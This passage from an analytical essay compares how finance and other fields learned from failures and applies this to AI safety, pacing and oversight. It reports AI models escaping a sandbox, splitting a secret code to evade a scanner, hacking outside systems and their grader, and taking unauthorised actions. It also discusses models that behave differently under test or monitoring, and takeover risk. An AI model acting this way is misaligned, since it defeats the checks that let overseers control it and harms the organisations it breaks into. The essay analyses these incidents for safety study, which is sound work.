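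The conditions that caused trouble in late 2007 resembled those of 2002, but Gordy and Willemann found that the rating agencies' models treated them as very unlikely. If the models had given a repeat of 2002 a reasonable chance, the products could not have earned even an investment-grade rating. So the agencies needed to make better use of the experience they already had, as well as wait for more.

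### A model of neglected risk

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012) presents a model in which overlooking an unlikely risk is enough to cause a crisis, even if nobody lies and investors don't borrow. Its main assumptions are that investors badly want safe investments and that people think only about the most likely outcomes.

Suppose an asset will pay $120 if the economy grows (an 80 per cent chance), $80 in a mild downturn (11 per cent) and $40 in a recession (9 per cent). These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. A bank can safely promise investors $40, because the asset always pays at least that much. But if everyone considers only the two most likely outcomes, they overlook the recession, and the bank can sell $80 of claims that seem perfectly safe.

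Then bad news changes the probabilities to 77, 11 and 12 per cent. A recession is now more likely than a mild downturn, so investors start to think about it and realise they would then get only 50 cents for each dollar the bank promised. The claims are still worth about 94 cents on the dollar on average, but investors bought them for safety, so they try to exchange them for government bonds. Banks would want to buy the claims back at a discount, but may not have enough money for all of them. The price can then fall to about half that of a government bond, even though the chance of a recession has risen by only three percentage points.

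Gennaioli and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier episodes. In the 1980s banks designed mortgage securities that would hold their value unless homeowners repaid their loans unusually early. When interest rates fell sharply in the early 1990s, homeowners repaid early in unprecedented numbers, and investors dumped the securities. These episodes make the model plausible but don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it. The model also assumes that investors care only about the worst outcome they can think of, which exaggerates people's fear of loss.

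The pace of innovation, which is not part of the model, affects how much damage a neglected risk does, because banks keep selling the claims until the bad news arrives. In the United States, issuance of structured products rose from at most $40 billion a quarter in most of 2005 to about $100 billion a quarter by the end of 2006. A year's delay in discovering the problem therefore cost far more in 2006 than it would have a few years earlier. Following Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses would have limited the losses even if nobody had foreseen the fall in house prices.

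### Were incentives to blame?

Another explanation is that the people who created and rated CDOs had little reason to look for the risks. The banks that issued the securities paid the rating agencies and could take their business elsewhere. Structured products brought in 44 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006. Regulators later found a message in which an analyst at one agency complained that its model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

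Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data from one of the three large rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that received a AAA rating with the share that the agency's own model supported. The actual share was larger in 84 per cent of cases, and larger by 12.1 percentage points on average. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. Neither the managers' experience nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades.

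Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA slices would have averaged a BBB rating if the agency had followed its model and its published standards. Lack of experience can't excuse such a serious failure of the rating process. But even BBB would have been far too generous for the mortgage CDOs. In Fitch's historical figures, fewer than 4 per cent of BBB-rated company bonds default within ten years, whereas the AAA slices that Cordell and colleagues studied lost more than half their value. The comparison is rough because Griffin and Tang's sample must include other kinds of CDO, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were also badly wrong.

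The banks' own losses also count against the idea that they knowingly sold bad CDOs. After allowing for differences between the deals, Cordell and colleagues found that the worst CDOs came from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, which all lost heavily on CDOs. Citigroup wrote down about $34 billion. Banks known for betting against mortgages did not produce the worst CDOs. Still, a bank's losses don't show that its staff were careful, since many received their bonuses before the losses appeared.

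Regulation may have made matters worse. Banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA-rated securities as against other investment-grade ones, which encouraged them to buy anything with that rating. In *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, Miller argues that regulatory factors like this could have spurred the growth of CDOs. This fits Wildavsky's warning that prevention can lead large organisations to respond to danger in the same way as each other.

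Incentives and slow feedback probably made each other worse. Banks and rating agencies earned their fees when a CDO was issued, but its faults took years to appear. If bad mortgages had failed within weeks, investors would have stopped trusting inflated ratings long before the market reached $641 billion.

### What changed after 2008

In response to the crisis, G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that standard derivatives, such as many credit default swaps, should go through *clearing houses*. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller, collects collateral from both, and covers losses from a common fund if one of them fails. Before the crisis, the insurer AIG had sold protection on CDOs without setting aside enough money to pay out if they collapsed, and the US government had to rescue it. Clearing makes it harder to build up such a position unnoticed, but it also connects many banks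 to one institution, whose failure could harm them all.

The Basel III agreement of 2010 required banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The minimum rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent of assets, weighted by risk, and regulators added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. This is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, because the money can absorb losses whatever their cause.

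Regulators also introduced regular *stress tests*, in which they describe a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would survive it. In the first big American test, in 2009, ten of the 19 largest banks needed a combined $75 billion in extra capital. Stress tests address neglected risk directly, because banks have to consider a bad outcome even if they think it unlikely. Downer's advice to plan for a nuclear meltdown follows the same reasoning.

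But regulators can test banks against the wrong disaster. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates. Rates then rose sharply, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after heavy losses on bonds that most people considered safe. The bank was not yet subject to the annual stress test, but that scenario would not have tested it against rising rates.

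Some risk has also moved outside the banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes British banks as resilient but lists weaknesses in private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) and among hedge funds. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to make similar trades in government bonds. If they all have to sell at once, prices could fall and force more sales. This is the kind of tight coupling that worried Perrow. The losses could then spread to the banks that lent to the funds.

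### Borrowing to build AI

The Bank of England gave its most prominent warning about AI companies, which are borrowing heavily to build data centres. It called their financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

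Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year. That is more than double last year's amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings. The Bank expects the need for finance to grow again in 2027 and to spread further into private credit.

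These companies' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion when leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment are added to their bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This figure measures commitments, not forecast losses. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that companies are paying for a rising share of AI construction with long-term debt and arrangements that don't appear on their balance sheets.

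The largest borrowers behind these debts earn a lot of money from established businesses, whereas the subprime borrowers behind CDOs had little to fall back on. But many of the loans depend on AI earning enough to pay for the data centres, so an investor who lends to a cloud company, a chip maker and a data-centre operator may be less diversified than it seems. Because the borrowing has grown so quickly, most of it has never been through a long slump in demand for AI.

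Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Bank gave this warning as it completed a review that reduces British banks' capital requirements, which could allow another £175 billion of lending. Recent shocks did test the banks, so their resilience is a fair argument for the change. But none of those shocks was a collapse in AI investment, and the capital that banks no longer have to hold would be useful if one happened.

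## How far these lessons apply to AI

OpenAI thinks people will learn to make AI safe largely by using it. Its best-known critics think this will work only until somebody builds a system so powerful that nobody can recover from its first serious failure. Both sides agree that trial and error made older technologies safer, but they disagree about how much AI resembles those technologies.

### The argument for learning from use

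OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases a model, watches what goes wrong, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave the original reason in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do mental work at least as well as people. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker versions first so that developers would be less likely to have only "one shot to get it right".

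Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained what this depends on. *Alignment* means getting an AI to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated early models with more caution than they seemed to need and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. This is close to Downer's explanation of why airliners are reliable, and it has the same weakness, that each step has to be small. OpenAI acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

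Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also thought the statement inclined the company towards releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. Aviation and drug regulators instead put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from its own testing of a model that could work alone for very long periods, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the instructions for the task's public benchmark, which say to submit results on GitHub. It was running in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should have blocked this. After an hour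 it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its work, whereas earlier models had given up.

On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner stopped it from using a secret access code, so it split the code into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI's tests had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and retrained the model. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can halt the work, then restored limited access.

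OpenAI's discoveries are good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. They are weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because OpenAI made them with a few closely monitored users. The Wright brothers limited their risk in a similar way by flying low over sand.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI accidents were unavoidable and suggested public reporting modelled on aviation (Gizchina, *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable*, 2026). In October he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026). By November, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had got out of control and broken into government systems and several companies. Altman called these incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only known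 way to make the technology safe (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* ["Altman Says AI Safety and Progress Are Hard to Reconcile"], 2026).

Wildavsky would probably have agreed. But Short's objection to Wildavsky also applies here, since the organisations that suffered the break-ins hadn't chosen to take part in the trial.

Even OpenAI doesn't want to rely on trial and error indefinitely. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people) without being able to robustly align and control them. It also says safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches the ability to improve itself.

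Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason for thinking society has time to learn. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the slower pace of human and organisational change will determine when society feels the effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that safety is a major reason organisations are slow to adopt AI for high-stakes work. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If most hospitals wait to adopt such a tool, the first few to use it can discover a fault like this before the others rely on it.

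Slow adoption gives less protection against harms that don't depend on adoption. A criminal with a capable model has no reason to wait, and OpenAI's model escaped from its sandbox before any customer had used it. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want to make resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, central to managing AI's risks.

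### The argument that one failure could be the last

The physicist Max Tegmark agrees that learning from mistakes used to work. People invented fire and then fire extinguishers, and cars and then seat belts. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) describes a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. Falling behind in wisdom was tolerable while the mistakes were small. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, he wrote, people need the wisdom in advance, because they may not get a second chance. The following year he called learning from mistakes "an awful strategy" for such technologies (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017).

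Tegmark's example of nuclear weapons partly weakens his argument. He notes that the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times, and people survived each of those mistakes and could study it. But Sagan's research suggests that the organisations involved often learned little from them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the argument in more detail in *AGI Ruin*. Developers can experiment on weak AI systems and survive their mistakes. But a misaligned system might at some point be capable enough to kill everybody, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Developers' method for aligning such a system must therefore work on the "first critical try".

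Yudkowsky thinks weaker AI systems will be a poor guide to more capable ones. Some problems may appear only in very capable systems, or come back after developers seem to have fixed them. For instance, a system might deliberately appear more aligned than it is. He has not measured when such deception would begin, but he says that if you knew nothing else, you might guess about halfway through the order in which problems appear. About half the problems would then first appear after AI had begun to deceive its developers.

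In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to sending a probe to Mars. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander so that they could correct its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This cut the radio link they needed to fix the error, and they never regained contact. OpenAI could similarly lose its ability to pause or retrain a model if the model interfered with those controls.

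Another probe, Mars Observer, was lost in 1993 after 11 months in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a valve that slowly leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour into the feed lines. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics, but its tests on Earth couldn't reproduce those months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the change from a weak AI to one that could kill everybody is much larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and that people understand AI much less well than spacecraft.

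In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to the earlier essay. He accepts that there will be a first critical try but rejects the claim that people can learn little before it. For example, researchers can study deception in systems too weak to overpower humans. He also expects developers to keep training AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so that alignment never has to survive one enormous jump in capability.

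But Christiano worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. Mortgage securities similarly sold well for years because rising house prices hid the bad loans.

Much of this disagreement is about how many of the important problems developers will discover from earlier systems. Suppose there are ten problems, each fatal if missed, and developers have the same independent chance of discovering each one through experience with weaker systems. If that chance is 90 per cent, they find all ten only 35 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent, they find all ten 90 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who both expect to learn a lot in advance could reach very different conclusions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay similarly argued that the dispute is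 over how much transfers, and that the essay doesn't specify how much.

A failed takeover attempt by an AI could also serve as a warning. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, on the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mentions a hypothetical AI that tries to take over with only a 10 per cent chance of success because it expects stronger rivals to appear later. People would probably survive the attempt and take the danger more seriously, but they still wouldn't know how a system with a 95 per cent chance would behave.

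A reviewer for Lawfare thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. This criticism seems fair. Yudkowsky is right that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone, and his critics mostly accept this, but it doesn't follow that such an error is likely.

### AI compared with the five fields

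OpenAI introduced three models within five weeks: GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. These dates reveal little about how much the models changed, since a new version may differ only slightly from the last. But three weeks before GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that another model, Astra, was the first to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

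The learning lag is harder to measure. OpenAI seems to have fixed its long-running model within weeks or a few months, but the lesson also has to spread across the field, and nobody knows whether other developers have applied it.

Independent investigation in AI has only just begun. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI invited them, whereas an airline can't choose whether its crashes are investigated.

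| Field | Time between generations | Learning lag | Visibility of errors | Reversibility | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 8 to 16 years | About 4 years (Comet, 737 MAX) | Crashes obvious, pilots' mistakes often hidden | Regulators can ground a type | Yes |
| Nuclear power | A few years in the 1960s | Over 18 months (Davis-Besse warning) | Meltdowns obvious, precursors easily overlooked | Plants can shut down, at high cost | Yes, after Three Mile Island |
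| Drugs | Each new drug starts afresh | Median 4.2 years to first safety event | Rare injuries stand out, common illnesses don't | Companies can withdraw a drug, but injuries may last | Yes, by regulators and academics |
| Software | Days to months | Minutes for a crash, two years for a PHP flaw | Crashes obvious, security flaws hidden | Usually easy, except for lost money or stolen data | Sometimes |
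| Finance | A few years | About a decade (CDOs) | Hidden while house prices rose | Rescues possible, losses remain | Mostly after the crisis |
| AI | Weeks between versions; unclear between generations | Weeks or months at OpenAI; unknown across the field | Break-ins can be obvious; deception may stay hidden | Access can be paused, but downloaded models can't be recalled | Invited assessors at OpenAI since November 2026; unknown elsewhere |

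Of the fields in this table, AI looks most like software, which is encouraging for mistakes that are small and easy to see. But software companies usually change a small part of an existing program, while AI developers sometimes train a whole new model, and nobody can list what has changed in its behaviour.

Mistakes can also be hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had made on GitHub, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own entries. That method was harmless, but if the model had published a way to attack a common program, closing the page would have been too late to keep it from spreading.

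### Why AI could be harder to learn from

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, unlike an aircraft cabin in a water tank. Some have said during a test that they seemed to be in one. Such a model may still behave the same way outside the test, but its good results are less reassuring. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A dishonest borrower might repay the ten and wait for a better opportunity. OpenAI concluded from the disguised access code that a model working for a long time can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions.

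Littlewood and Strigini's formula for predicting reliability from failure-free hours works only if conditions stay the same. If a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each, a million hours of tests may provide almost no evidence of how reliable it will be in the first hour of use. Developers can monitor real use closely, as OpenAI did, but this works only if the model doesn't also behave differently when it detects monitoring.

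Another difficulty is that every copy of a model has the same faults. OpenAI found in its July investigation that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When a pilot forgets a procedure, other pilots usually remember it, but a weakness like this affects every user who gives the model a long task. Such correlated failures make the usual remedy, adding a second check, less effective. OpenAI's 2025 statement describes stacking defences so that all of them would have to fail before an accident, but if one defence is another copy of the same model, it may miss the mistakes that the first copy makes.

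Because copies share the same model, a developer can also replace every copy on its own computers at once, whereas airlines had to retrain crews one by one after the 727 crashes. The developer can't replace copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, and it then stayed aligned through longer tasks.

AI could also shorten the time available for learning by speeding up its own development. The method that OpenAI's model published on GitHub was a better way to train a small language model. Six later record-breaking entries on the benchmark cited it. For one of them, Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had found the method and built on it.

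However, the task was small and easy to score. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in AI's performance between work that computers can check and open-ended work. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

If a generation of models stays in use for 12 months and the learning lag is six months, each lesson protects people for six months. If AI halves the time between generations but not the lag, the lesson arrives just as the generation goes out of use and protects nobody. If AI halves both, the lesson protects people for three months, the same share of the generation's life as before. How long lessons remain useful therefore depends partly on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up the development of new models.

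### Why AI could be easier to learn from

AI developers can repeat their accidents more cheaply than people in any other field, and without hurting anyone. Farnborough's staff had to build a water tank and wait for the navy to recover wreckage before they could explain the Comet crashes. OpenAI recreated on a computer some of the situations in which its model had misbehaved, added the new safeguards, and found that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The replays weren't exact, because the model doesn't always act the same way and the engineers couldn't reconstruct every situation perfectly.

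OpenAI rated every action that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. These actions did little or no damage, but the FAA's 1996 team on cockpit automation would have warned against concluding that such behaviour is safe.

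AI can also do some of the safety work. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI reported that critiques written by AI had helped people notice flaws, and that it had used the o1 model's reasoning ability to improve that model's alignment. OpenAI also suggested that AI might one day make *formal verification* practical on a large scale. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never reading the wrong part of a computer's memory.

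A simple program can check a proof of this kind, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The proof also prevents a whole class of errors before one happens, which is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense. But it covers only the property that somebody has written down. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that the program gives the right answers. Nobody knows how to write "this model won't deceive its users" in a form that a computer could check.

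Christiano expects AI to help with alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks checking an idea is nearly always much easier than coming up with it, so people could judge suggestions they wouldn't have thought of themselves. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, because AI would also speed up the development of more capable systems.

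OpenAI's work with o1 fits Christiano's prediction, but the company acknowledged that nobody had yet proved that the same approach would work for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky worries most about faults that nobody has yet measured and that might appear only in much larger systems. AI may be able to shorten the rest of the learning lag once researchers have found a fault and can measure it, but it is less clear how much AI can help them notice the fault.

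### Which harms people can learn from now

Trial and error works only when people can survive the errors, notice them, and learn from them in time. Many everyday AI mistakes meet these conditions. If a model gives a programmer code that doesn't run, the programmer notices at once and loses little. The model's developer may correct the fault in the next version, a few weeks later.

Some everyday mistakes are much harder to see. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice than a doctor would, some of its users would become ill, but most of those people might have become ill anyway. Doctors had the same problem with Vioxx until a controlled trial settled the question. A two-year trial of an AI model would end after most people had stopped using that model. Lessons about gradual changes in people's habits, skills or jobs could take even longer.

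Break-ins by AI agents are a less certain case. Companies and governments have survived them so far, and victims can report what happened. But Astra's abilities suggest that the same kind of failure could do far more damage in a later model. If an agent can defeat well-protected systems, its unauthorised entry into another employee's machine is an emergency rather than a nuisance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a series of defences, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. In September, the company also dropped plans to release one model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026)). These measures could keep such errors survivable for longer, but they don't reduce how much harm a model could do if it got past them.

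If an AI could stop people from correcting it, an error might not be survivable. People would have to learn only from less serious failures that come first, such as when a model found its way out of OpenAI's sandbox. When that model disguised the access code to get around the scanner, it told the user so in its comments. Staff could learn a lot from that failure, but they would have learned much less if the model had kept quiet.

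## Ways to keep safety learning ahead of AI progress

When AI models change faster than people learn from their failures, developers can change them more slowly, take smaller steps, let fewer people use each new model, or find and fix faults sooner. These ideas gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that during a test of their hacking ability, the agents attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

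### Slowing development

The 1974 pause in gene splicing gave scientists time to test how dangerous their experiments were, and Amodei thinks AI developers could now use extra time similarly. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so nobody could have studied those dangers in them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

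Anthropic has since taken much smaller steps. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

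Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the run will benefit from those improvements when it starts in January. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them during the six weeks. If it would have made their research faster by an illustrative 6 per cent, they lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

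The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new leading model. Lifland estimates that keeping it in place while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

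In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and reached a similar result. During each wait, research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the delays are all well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The six weeks may still be useful if they are spent preparing for danger and not only postponing it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). If they stayed there for only six weeks, they would do more than 11 person-years of work before the next model's training begins. Outsiders have a harder time telling how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused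 For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

The main drawback of slowing down is that competitors may not slow down too. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

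Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests how one company could limit that cost. The company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if no other company stopped too. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, works more like grounding a type of aircraft. A developer that found a dangerous capability would tell the others, and all of them would stop related work until they had met certain safety thresholds. Amodei warns that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

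Lifland thinks even a coordinated American slowdown would be too short, because he expects it to take many years to make the risk very small. He thinks the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, which a six-week delay can't settle.

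### Taking smaller steps

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped reactors from getting bigger by capping their heat output. AI has no equally obvious measure of size, but OpenAI's chief scientist proposes one in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number means better predictions. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

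Such a limit would give regulators a measure of step size that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's judgement, which they lacked with the 737 MAX. But a company could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

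Companies can also improve a model after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 per cent of the speed of the leading downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same is true of the largest companies' models, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

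A cap could even lead to a larger step later. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies couldn't fully use, and if the companies then relaxed or broke the cap, they could apply all these methods at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap because the benefit of the extra time would probably outweigh this risk, but they would also like to limit research on training methods.

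Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. A model that predicts slightly better could behave very differently when it isn't monitored, much as a small change to the 737 removed a protection its pilots relied on.

### Testing before release

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares powerful AI models to aircraft and proposes a regulator like the FAA. Independent testers would check large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei had previously asked only for more transparency, because he thought rules written before the dangers were clear might miss the important ones. He cites Collingridge's dilemma as one source of this problem.

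Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Approval would depend on disputed judgements made under strong commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Westover also compares this kind of testing to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

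The comparison with aviation is also less reassuring if Downer is right that regulators really rely on the service records of similar aircraft, because AI has no such record. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities, such as exploiting a security flaw, but they cannot show that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. Lifland expects many problems with giving government the power to block models but still prefers it to trusting the companies.

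Requiring a minimum testing period instead of a judgement could avoid some of the disputes. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor can easily check the dates. But no fixed period will reveal faults that take longer to appear, and annawang expects more capable models to have more of these.

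### Limiting who uses a model

Spotify gives a new version of its app to 1 per cent of users first, and companies can release AI models gradually too. In 2026 the US government forced some AI companies to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The government had published few rules, so other developers could learn little from its decisions.

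Restricted release makes customers wait. It also slows learning, because a small group of users may never encounter a rare fault. A more serious objection is that much of the danger now comes before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so restricting customers' access would not have stopped them.

For the same reason, the companies' own precautions have focused on training and testing. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and add real-time monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy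 teams, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet. BOAC had no comparable criteria when it put its Comets back into service in 1954.

### Finding and fixing faults sooner

For months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had been training models that could all use what was in effect a shared message board. The company noticed this only after the attack, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. It then paused some training for two weeks and introduced automated monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff must stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts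 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

An hour is much better than months, but Knight Capital's disastrous trading lasted only 45 minutes. The hour also starts only when a monitor flags something. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reveal what the model is trying to do.

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report failures. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws.

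California's definition leaves out many precursors. It mostly covers failures that have already killed or injured someone or caused a catastrophe, although it also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A model that escapes from a sandbox and does no harm may not count, even though aviation learned a great deal from reports of such near misses. California will also publish only anonymised summaries, once a year, and by then developers may have replaced the models.

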